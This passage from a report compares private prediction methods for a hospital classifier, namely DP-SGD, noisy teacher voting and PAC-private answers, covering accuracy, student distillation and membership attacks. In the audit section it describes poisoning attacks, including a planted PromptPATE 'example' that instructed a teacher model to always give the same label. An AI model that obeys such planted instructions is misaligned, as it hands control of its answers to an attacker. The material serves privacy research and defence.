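Private query answering has improved since then. With Gaussian noise and exact accounting, a unanimous vote of 256 teachers would stay above 73% accuracy until nearly 500 queries, which delays the point where a private model becomes more accurate but doesn't eliminate it. PAC privacy changes the comparison more, because unanimous answers stay exact however many queries the service handles. Private training has also become far more accurate.

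### How accurate is private training now?

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy that Zhu and colleagues cite for DP-SGD without public photographs is 72.32% at ε = 1, from a network pretrained on images generated by random processes. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, retested 11 recent methods for private training. All 11 gave results consistent with their published ones in the original setting, but only seven fully delivered their claimed improvement on other datasets or networks. A lead of one or two percentage points in this field is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

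Newer results don't clearly beat that figure. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64.4%, 71.1% and 72.8% for its own method at three privacy levels, so its best result is only half a point higher.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, but its guarantee is narrower. The method protects the pictures but treats their labels as public, whereas DP-SGD protects both. The hospital's labels show whether a patient responded to the drug, which may be the most sensitive part of the record. It is also unclear whether the proof covers the finished parameters. The method randomises the network's output probabilities before calculating the loss, but each update still depends on the input in other ways. In a linear model, for example, the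 gradient is the input multiplied by an error term, and only the error term is noisy.

Pretraining on public photographs improves accuracy far more than better algorithms do. In 2022, a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with DP-SGD reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and Bao and Bindschaedler list a later result of 96.7%.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, got 96.6% at the same ε without DP-SGD. They used CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, to turn each private picture into a list of 768 numbers. For each class, they grouped the lists into clusters and noisily estimated each cluster's centre and spread. They then drew artificial lists from those estimates and trained a small network on them. Anyone could train a different kind of classifier on the same artificial data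 without further privacy loss. Like many researchers, they did not count tuning their settings toward ε.

### Photographs are a flattering test

CIFAR-10 contains images of everyday objects, which public collections already cover well. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested private training on chest X-rays and on retinal images from people with diabetes. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

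The ImageNet-pretrained network that gets 94.7% on CIFAR-10 scored about 78.5% on the X-rays at ε = 1. A simpler model with fixed image filters and no public data scored 78.2%, so pretraining added almost nothing. Pretraining helped more on the retinal images, raising the score from 63.7% to 69.3%, but the pretrained network scored 83.6% without privacy. The choice of public model also matters, since a different network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet has reached 86.3% on the X-rays at ε = 1.

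These guarantees also protect one image at a time. The X-ray collection has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient, so a typical patient gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

On text, a privately trained model can be more accurate than a service that answers queries privately. *DP-KFC* (2026) reports that a logistic regression trained with DP-SGD at ε = 2.8 classified 83.1% of IMDb film reviews correctly. The paper's own method, which rescales the gradients to reduce the damage from noise, reached 85.8%. The PAC-private service reached 69.1% on the same collection at its smallest privacy budget.

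The guarantee at ε = 2.8 is weak, because it allows membership guesses to be right up to 94% of the time. But under the same limit, the PAC-private service could answer only about 1,900 queries at 2⁻¹² nats each, and its accuracy at that per-query budget was 74.3%. Part of the gap may come from the models, since 128 logistic regressions might have agreed more often than the BERT networks did.

### Training a student on private answers

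To distil a student, the hospital collects unlabelled cases, submits them to its own private service and trains a new model on the answers. The training uses no private records, only the unlabelled cases and labels that the hospital could already have published. The leak therefore depends on the number of labels, not on how often anyone queries the student afterwards.

The labels count toward the same privacy budget as the answers doctors receive. If the hospital gave a million answers and also produced 210,000 labels to train a student model, with each answer and label using 2⁻³² nats, the limit on the accuracy of membership guesses would rise from 51.08% to 51.19%.

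The privacy guarantee covers only the private training pool, so the unlabelled cases must be safe to use without it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a service could save its users' queries for this purpose. In a hospital, those queries describe patients, and a published student model could leak information about them. The hospital must also choose the cases without consulting its private records. The cases should include every class and resemble the private data closely enough for the models to agree on many of them.

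Such data can be hard to find. Zhu and colleagues tried distillation only on CIFAR-10 because they knew of no suitable collection for their other five datasets. For tabular data, the hospital could generate artificial records, as TabPATE does.

Wrong labels are the other difficulty. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels*, point out that stronger privacy means more wrong labels from a noisy vote, and that a deep network has enough capacity to memorise them. Because networks usually learn the correct labels first, the researchers trained two networks and had each select the examples with the smallest errors for the other to learn from. They removed the labels from suspicious examples but kept the pictures as unlabelled training data. Their students were more accurate than the original PATE students on pictures of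 clothing and house numbers.

### Testing a noisy label

Under PAC privacy, the hospital can often tell which labels the noise might have changed, because it knows how much noise it added. Zhu and colleagues use this in a confidence filter. Let r be the noisy vector, w the class with the highest entry and Σ the covariance of the noise. Let e_w and e_j be the vectors that stand for a label of w and a label of j. For every other class j, the hospital calculates

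T_j = (e_w − e_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − e_j) / √((e_w − e_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e_w − e_j)).

If the secret model's label was really j, T_j follows a standard normal distribution, which exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. The hospital keeps the label only if T_j is at least 2.33 for every j, so a label that the noise has changed passes the test at most 1% of the time. The test leaks nothing more, because Σ is not secret.

A unanimous label has no noise, so it always passes. In the 100–28 split at 2⁻³² nats, the noise is so large that the test can hardly distinguish the two possible labels, and it rejects about 98% of such labels. Half of the 2% that pass differ from the secret model's label, but the filter still works well because so few contested labels pass.

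The filter also can't detect the secret model's mistakes. If all 128 models label a deer as a horse, the filter accepts that label.

### A student that beats its teacher

Zhu and colleagues tested distillation with the 210,000 ImageNet pictures they had submitted to their CIFAR-10 service. The filter kept 84,295 of the labels. More than 95% of these were correct, compared with at most 34% of the labels it rejected. They then trained a Wide-ResNet from scratch on the kept labels and tested it on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over five runs.

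| Private labels requested | Labels that passed | Limit on membership guesses | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,989 | 50.08% | 64.0% |
| 20,000 | 7,951 | 50.15% | 81.3% |
| 40,000 | 15,983 | 50.22% | 84.9% |
| 80,000 | 32,070 | 50.31% | 87.7% |
| 160,000 | 64,136 | 50.43% | 91.2% |
| 210,000 | 84,295 | 50.49% | 91.9% |

The private service that supplied the labels was only 87.79% accurate on the same test pictures, although its secret model was 95.80% accurate before the noise. The student learned mainly from unanimous labels, which had no noise, and it adds no noise to its own answers. It can therefore give a sensible answer to a picture that would have divided the 128 models. It also trained on more pictures, and more varied ones, than each of those models, which had about 25,000.

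The student was still four points less accurate than the secret model without noise. One likely reason is that the filter discards the hardest pictures, so the student trains on few of them.

The test was favourable in one respect, because someone had already sorted the ImageNet pictures so that each belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A hospital that gathered public scans would also collect some that fit none of its categories, and the models might agree on a wrong label for some of those.

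### What the match to ε ≈ 0.02 means

Zhu and colleagues note that differential privacy gives the same 50.49% limit at ε ≈ 0.02. The two limits match for an attacker who starts from even odds and whose success is averaged over all guesses, but they can differ for other attacks. The match does not make the student differentially private.

An attacker who tolerates only one false accusation per thousand non-members could identify at most 0.103% of members under differential privacy with ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Under the information budget behind the student, about 0.00005 nats, the limit is 0.17%. Both limits are tiny, but the PAC limit on the attacker's gain over chance (0.1%) is more than 20 times as large. An ε of about 0.1 is a weaker guarantee than 0.02, but it would still keep this attacker below 0.112%.

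### Accuracy with and without public data

The main CIFAR-10 results fall into two groups, depending on whether the developer has public pictures.

| Public data | What the owner offers | Accuracy | Privacy guarantee | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model trained with DP-SGD | 72.3% | ε = 1 | None |
| None | PAC-private answers | 87.8% | Same membership limit as ε = 1 | 477 million |
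| Unlabelled ImageNet pictures | Student | 91.9% | Membership guesses at most 50.49% correct | None |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet | Model adjusted with DP-SGD | 94.7–96.7% | ε = 1 | None |
| CLIP | Model trained on private artificial data | 96.6% | ε = 1 | None |

Without public data, answering queries privately was 15 points more accurate than training a model privately. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues compare 56.1% accuracy for their service with 43.3% for DP-SGD at ε = 3. With a good pretrained network, private training was more accurate on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is uneven because the PAC-private models had no pretraining.

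### Choosing for a particular service

The number of queries matters less than it did in 2020. Noisy voting is still practical only for a small number of queries, but a PAC-private service at 2⁻³² nats per answer could run for decades. At 50 queries a day, a hospital would take more than 11 years to use as much of its privacy budget as the 210,000 labels did, so it would have little reason to distil a student just to save privacy budget. Better reasons would be higher accuracy and letting doctors run the model on their own computers, where their patients' details would stay private.

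If a public model already handles similar data well, private training is probably the best first choice. It gives the stronger privacy guarantee, and the hospital can publish the resulting model. Given the medical results, the hospital should test private training on its own kind of scan rather than rely on results from photographs. If the hospital has unlabelled public cases but no suitable pretrained model, a student model is more attractive.

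DP-SGD doesn't apply to boosted trees, whereas private answers work with any classifier. Distillation can change the type of model, so a hospital could use boosted trees to produce the labels and publish a neural network or a simple linear model. If a regulator or contract requires differential privacy, PAC-private answers and the students trained on them don't qualify, but a PATE student does.

With only 964 patients, as in the LORIS cohort, every differentially private option is weak. Private training at ε = 1 makes the model much less accurate, and a noisy vote would use about ε = 1 on its first answer. PAC privacy may do better, but its published classification tests used at least 25,000 records. The hospital could test this with little computation by training 128 logistic regressions and counting how often they disagree.

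For large networks, the choice can depend on how much computation each method needs. Bao and Bindschaedler report that one pass through the data with DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as usual. A PAC-private service needs the equivalent of 64 ordinary training runs and must then run all 128 models for every query. Training a student model adds one more run, but afterwards only the student has to answer queries. For a busy service, the computation this saves could soon exceed the computation used to train the student.

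There is little public evidence of private prediction in everyday use. Zhu and colleagues say it "has seen limited adoption" and name no working service. They see more interest in using it for language models, but the two examples they cite are research methods. The 2014 click-prediction project that Dwork and Feldman describe ended when its lab closed. A hospital that launched such a service would have benchmark results to guide it, but no record of how one performs with real users.

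## What do the guarantees leave exposed?

Researchers have had no working service to study, so they have tested private prediction by attacking their own versions of it. A privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack sets a lower one. A wide gap between the two can mean that the proven limit is higher than it needs to be or that the attack is too weak.

### Attacks on noisy votes

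In a 2024 audit, Chadha and colleagues attacked PATE, PromptPATE, CaPC and Private-kNN. In CaPC, several organisations each train one teacher on their own data. Private-kNN uses individual records instead of trained teachers. For each query, it draws about a fifth of the records at random and counts the labels of the 200 most similar to the query as votes. All four systems add Gaussian noise to the vote counts and release the label with the highest noisy count.

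The attacker had to work out from the answers whether the training data included a particular record. Under the weakest assumption, the record was ordinary and the attacker could repeat one well-chosen question. A second attacker could also repeat a question but planted a mislabelled record, a tactic called poisoning. A third planted a harmful record but saw only the answers to ordinary test questions, as happens when a service labels public data to train a student model.

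Each answer leaks so little that the audit needed about 100 million simulated runs per query to detect the leakage. Retraining 200 or more teachers for every run was infeasible, so for PATE and CaPC the researchers estimated how often teachers vote for each class and drew votes from those estimates. They measured the Rényi loss of each answer separately and added up the losses, because 1,000 answers with ten classes can form 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences.

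For PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE, the exact formula for a Gaussian vote confirmed that Papernot and colleagues' data-dependent bound is too cautious.

Repeating a question makes it easier to infer whether a record was in the training data. In the 130–120 vote from earlier, suppose an attacker knows every other vote, and the target's record would move one vote to the losing side. With σ = 40, the attacker guesses membership correctly 50.7% of the time from one answer and 67% of the time from 1,000 answers to the same question. Even an attacker who saw all the noisy counts would be right at most Φ(√(T/2)/σ) of the time, where T is the number of answers and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 1,000 answers, this limit is 71%. The usual conversion gives ε ≈ 6.5 for the same answers at δ = 10⁻⁶, which would allow 99.8% accuracy.

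PATE leaked the least relative to its exact limit, followed by CaPC and then PromptPATE, where the attacks came close to the highest leakage possible. The order matches how easily one record can change a vote. A PATE teacher learns from hundreds of randomly assigned records, so adding another often doesn't change its vote. A PromptPATE teacher has a single example, and an attacker who replaces it can usually decide how that teacher votes.

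Leakage was much lower in every system, and negligible for PATE, when the questions were ordinary ones rather than ones the attacker chose. This is reassuring for a hospital that uses PATE only to train a student, although Chadha and colleagues point out that someone might design a poisoned record that affects many ordinary questions. PromptPATE still leaked substantially in this test. One of the planted "examples" was an instruction to always give the same label, which changed the teacher's vote on every question.

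The strongest attacks repeated one question, so the hospital could store each answer and return it whenever that question comes up again. In the 130–120 example, this would keep the attacker at 50.7%. But an attacker could change the question slightly each time, so the hospital would also need to recognise near-copies.

Poisoning helped the attacker most against PATE, where a mislabelled record was more likely than an ordinary one to change a teacher's vote. Against Private-kNN, the most harmful record was an artificial list of numbers placed close to many test questions. On text, this record leaked about twice as much as the worst mislabelled record from the dataset. To plant it, an attacker needs access to the numerical form in which the system stores texts, and an ordinary contributor wouldn't have that access.

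A hospital that accepts records from outside clinics should expect some of them to be wrong or malicious. Differential privacy still holds, because it covers every possible dataset, including poisoned ones. Poisoning can increase the actual leakage, but not beyond the guaranteed limit. PAC privacy's limit on what answers reveal about the secret subset also holds for any pool. But planted records that make the 128 models disagree would replace exact answers with random ones, so an attacker could ruin the service without learning anything.

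### The best possible test of PAC-private answers

Zhu and colleagues could test their service with the best membership rule possible given its answers, because there are only 128 candidate subsets. The attacker keeps the same running belief as the hospital, adds up the probabilities of the 64 subsets that contain a record, and guesses "member" if the total exceeds one half.

They ran this attack 1,000 times on the CIFAR-10 service, using randomly chosen training images as questions. After a million questions, the results were:

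| Budget per query | Limit on membership guesses | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² nats | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ nats | 100% | 64.86% |
| 2⁻²⁰ nats | 100% | 52.49% |
| 2⁻²⁴ nats | 67.09% | 50.47% |
| 2⁻²⁸ nats | 54.31% | 50.00% |
| 2⁻³² nats | 51.08% | 49.85% |

At 2⁻²⁴, the attacker gained less than half a percentage point, although the guarantee allows 17. The attacker used an optimal rule for guessing but did not ask optimal questions. Zhu and colleagues note that finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. Many random questions get unanimous answers, which reveal nothing about the secret subset but still count toward the budget.

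Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured this waste in their text service by comparing ln 128 with the uncertainty that remained after each session. The tokens had leaked only 17% to 19% of the budget charged for them. The adapters disagreed on about the same share of tokens, so an attacker who asked only questions on which they disagree might learn five or six times as fast.

Averaging over all 50,000 images also hides how much an attacker could learn about one chosen patient. Suppose the 64 models trained on the patient's record answer a query with one label and the other 64 answer with another, and the attacker repeats that query a million times at 2⁻²⁴ nats each. From the labels alone, the attacker could guess membership correctly about 61% of the time, much closer to the 67% limit than to the measured 50.47%. Few records would split the models this completely, but an unusual or mislabelled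 one might come close.

### Any dataset, or an assumed draw

PAC privacy covers a secret only if it was drawn by a known random process. Differential privacy covers any dataset, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is the stronger guarantee in this respect.

Xiao and Devadas connect differential privacy to PAC privacy by showing that an ε-differentially private mechanism reveals at most ε²n²/2 nats about a set of n records, whatever distribution the records came from. For the 964 patients in the LORIS cohort, this bound falls below 0.11 nats only if ε is less than 0.0005, so the connection is of little practical use. Conversely, a PAC guarantee doesn't generally imply a differential privacy guarantee.

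The assumed draw matters if anything about the secret leaks by another route. Suppose the attacker knows the 128 subsets, and an employee reveals which of ten patients were in the serving model's half. Each of those facts rules out about half of the remaining subsets. There is an 89% chance that only one subset fits all ten, which reveals the membership of everyone else in the pool before the attacker makes any queries. Under differential privacy, the guarantee for one record holds even if the attacker knows all the others.

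Zhu and colleagues exclude such side information by assumption. Keeping the list of subsets secret would also make the attack much harder.

### Presence in the wider pool

The only secret in the PAC-private service is which of the 128 subsets trained the serving model, and it contains at most 4.85 nats of information. The guarantee does not cover the patient records themselves. The hospital could publish all 964 patients' records and still satisfy PAC privacy at any budget, because the publication would have zero mutual information with the choice of subset.

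The hospital's answers also depend on the pool. Suppose one patient's record changes the label given by every model trained on it. Without that patient in the pool, all 128 models agree, and the service gives the same exact answer every time. With the patient, the models split 64 to 64, and at 2⁻³² nats each answer is a coin toss. An attacker who knows the other records can ask the question ten times and tell whether the patient is in the pool more than 99.9% of the time. For the same ten answers, the PAC guarantee limits the attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether the patient was in the *serving half* to 50.003%.

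The amount of noise also reveals whether the models agreed, because a covariance of zero means that they did. If the hospital published the covariance to help doctors judge an answer, attackers would also learn something about the pool.

Groups are easier to detect than individuals. If a cohort of 35 patients joins the pool, almost every subset will contain some of them, and a typical subset will contain 17 or 18. All 128 models may then change their answers in the same way. The service would release the new answers without noise, and the guarantee does not limit what an attacker could conclude about the cohort.

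Whether a person is in the pool can matter more than which half the hospital used. If the pool contains only patients with HIV or cancer, as in Jebreel and colleagues' example, presence in either half reveals the diagnosis. With a noisy vote, the whole pool is the protected dataset, so differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about whether a person is in it.

Defenders of PAC privacy can reply that its threat model explicitly assumes the attacker knows the pool, which is realistic for some pools, such as a list of everyone registered with a clinic. The guarantee also matches a standard membership test, in which researchers train a model on a random half of a dataset and an attacker guesses which half. Xiao and Devadas add that the limit holds for attackers who know less. That is true of guesses about the secret half, but it doesn't help someone who wants to hide that they are in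 the pool.

The definition is broader than this service. A hospital could treat the entire pool as a random draw from a wider population and set the noise accordingly. But it would need to justify the assumed distribution and train models on many other draws from that population, which would require records it doesn't have.

### An average can hide a rare disaster

A service could publish the complete list of patients in the secret subset 2% of the time and otherwise publish nothing. Its mutual information would be 0.02 × 4.85, or about 0.097 nats, which is within the 0.11 nats that Zhu and colleagues match to ε = 1.

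The membership limit still holds, since over many runs the attacker guesses right 51% of the time, far below the permitted 73.1%. But one run in 50 exposes everyone. Differential privacy would allow this only if δ were at least 0.02, which is 2,000 times the usual 10⁻⁵.

This weakness comes from the definition, which limits an attacker's average success over draws of the secret and the random noise. That limit applies to every record in the pool, not just to the average patient. The Gaussian mechanism, however, never publishes the secret outright, and at a small budget each answer changes an attacker's belief only slightly.

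Even so, the hospital's adaptive noise allows a milder version. The noise shrinks as the hospital's running belief moves toward one side, so the remaining uncertainty can disappear quickly. In the idealised attack with a 64–64 split, if the attacker can see the noisy vectors, the mathematics of the belief update implies that about one run in 200 will have revealed the patient's membership with near certainty by the time the answers have used 0.11 nats.

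The hospital could prevent this by stopping the service, or refusing to reduce the noise further, once its belief about any patient passes a set level. It would have to design that rule carefully, because when it stopped would depend on the secret.

The distinction between average leakage and rare, large leaks may matter more as researchers move away from Gaussian noise. Zhang and Vorobeychik optimise the noise distribution so that the mechanism uses its whole privacy budget. Their measure of leakage is also an average. Optimising to meet an average does not in itself prevent rare, large leaks, so anyone using such a method should check for them separately.

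### Equal limits can mean different protection

As with the student model, guarantees with the same membership limit can protect differently against other attacks, and the difference is much larger at ε = 1. Differential privacy there lets an attacker who accepts one false accusation per thousand non-members identify at most 0.27% of members, while the PAC definition allows up to 29% at the matching budget of 0.11 nats. The Gaussian mechanism should leak far less than that, but a hospital worried about confident accusations would still need a PAC budget much smaller than 0.11 nats.

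The match also skewed the accuracy comparison between PAC privacy and noisy voting, this time against voting. Zhu and colleagues matched the two methods using the general 73.1% limit, which covers every mechanism with ε = 1. For a Gaussian vote with the noise they used, the exact limit Φ(√(T/2)/σ) is 55.3%. Voting therefore had to meet a much stricter limit than PAC privacy.

With both methods held to exactly 73.1%, the vote would need 4.6 times less noise and could answer about 21 times as many queries at the same accuracy. With two classes, a unanimous vote of 500 teachers would be right 99.9% of the time instead of 75% for 10,000 queries, and 62% instead of 53% for a million. PAC privacy keeps its advantage at very high volumes, but the published comparison exaggerates that advantage for a service that expects thousands of queries.

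### One budget for every attack

PAC privacy is useful in practice because a single budget limits the success rate of any attack on the secret. For example, after a million answers at 2⁻³² nats each, an attacker's chance of identifying the whole secret subset rises from 0.78% to at most 0.98%. Differential privacy also covers every attack, but converting ε into a success rate can take a separate analysis for each attack goal.

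Zhu and colleagues also count the treatment of groups as an advantage. If an attacker must correctly guess whether each of several patients is in the secret subset, the starting chance of success falls as the number of patients grows, down to a minimum of 1 in 128. The same budget therefore gives a lower limit on the attacker's success. With a Gaussian vote, by contrast, the Rényi loss can grow with m² if m patients are in different teachers' parts, so a cohort of 35 could have 1,225 times the loss of one patient.

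The comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because the two guarantees limit different inferences about the group. The PAC limit is lower mainly because the attacker has to name the whole subset, which is harder. With 0.11 nats, the chance of doing so can still rise tenfold, from 0.78% to about 7.7%. The PAC guarantee also concerns which members of a known group the hospital happened to draw. The attack on LORIS tested whether a cohort was in the data at all, which the PAC guarantee doesn't cover and differential privacy covers only weakly.

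### Facts about the population

Neither guarantee hides what is true of patients in general. If the hospital's records show that a drug rarely helps people with a certain blood marker, the classifier should learn this and reflect it in its answers to doctors. An insurer who knows that someone has the marker can then predict that the drug probably won't help them, even if they have never visited the hospital.

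A noisy vote releases such patterns because many teachers learn them independently, and a PAC-private service releases them because all 128 models agree. The classifier can't work without releasing them, so the hospital needs other safeguards, such as rules on who may use the service and for what purpose.

### Memorised text

A service that generates text might reproduce a patient's notes, which a classifier that returns only hard labels can't do. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested for this with canaries, made-up passages planted in the training data to see whether the model would reproduce them. In the first test, it reproduced none. Even when they repeated a canary 4,096 times in a separate test, the model never ranked it first.

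They therefore made the 64 adapters whose subsets contained the canary vote for its next token whenever the text reached the canary's opening words, while the others voted as usual. They ran 2,000 trials for each of two canaries at each budget and compared how often the token appeared when the secret subset contained the canary and when it did not.

Without noise, the difference was practically 100 percentage points, so the token revealed membership almost perfectly. At 2⁻⁴ nats the difference fell to between 26 and 28 points, and at 2⁻¹⁶ it was indistinguishable from zero. Even then, the service produced the canary's token about half the time, at a rate of 48.9% to 51.3% when the secret subset contained the canary and 50.6% to 51.2% when it did not.

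The noise hid which half of the pool the service used by making the token equally likely to appear in either case. Someone reading the output couldn't tell whether the canary was in the secret subset, but could still read part of the canary. Each trial released only one token, so the experiment doesn't show that the service would release a long passage in full. If each token of a 20-token passage had an independent 50% chance of appearing, the complete passage would appear about once in a million attempts.

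Repeated text is a greater risk. If the same sentence appears in ten patients' notes, about 127 of the 128 subsets should contain at least one copy. If the models memorised it, nearly all of them would vote for the same words, and the service would add no noise where they all agreed. The service blocked any token outside the public model's 200 most likely choices, which stopped some canaries completely, but names and common medical terms could easily be among those choices.

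Differential privacy gives more protection to text that appears in only one person's record. If the service would almost never produce a passage without that record, a small ε and δ ensure that it will almost never produce it with the record. This protection weakens when several people's records contain the same passage, and a secret that appears in enough of them gets no more protection than any other common phrase. A hospital that wants to keep particular names or phrases out of its answers has to remove them from the training data or filter the output.
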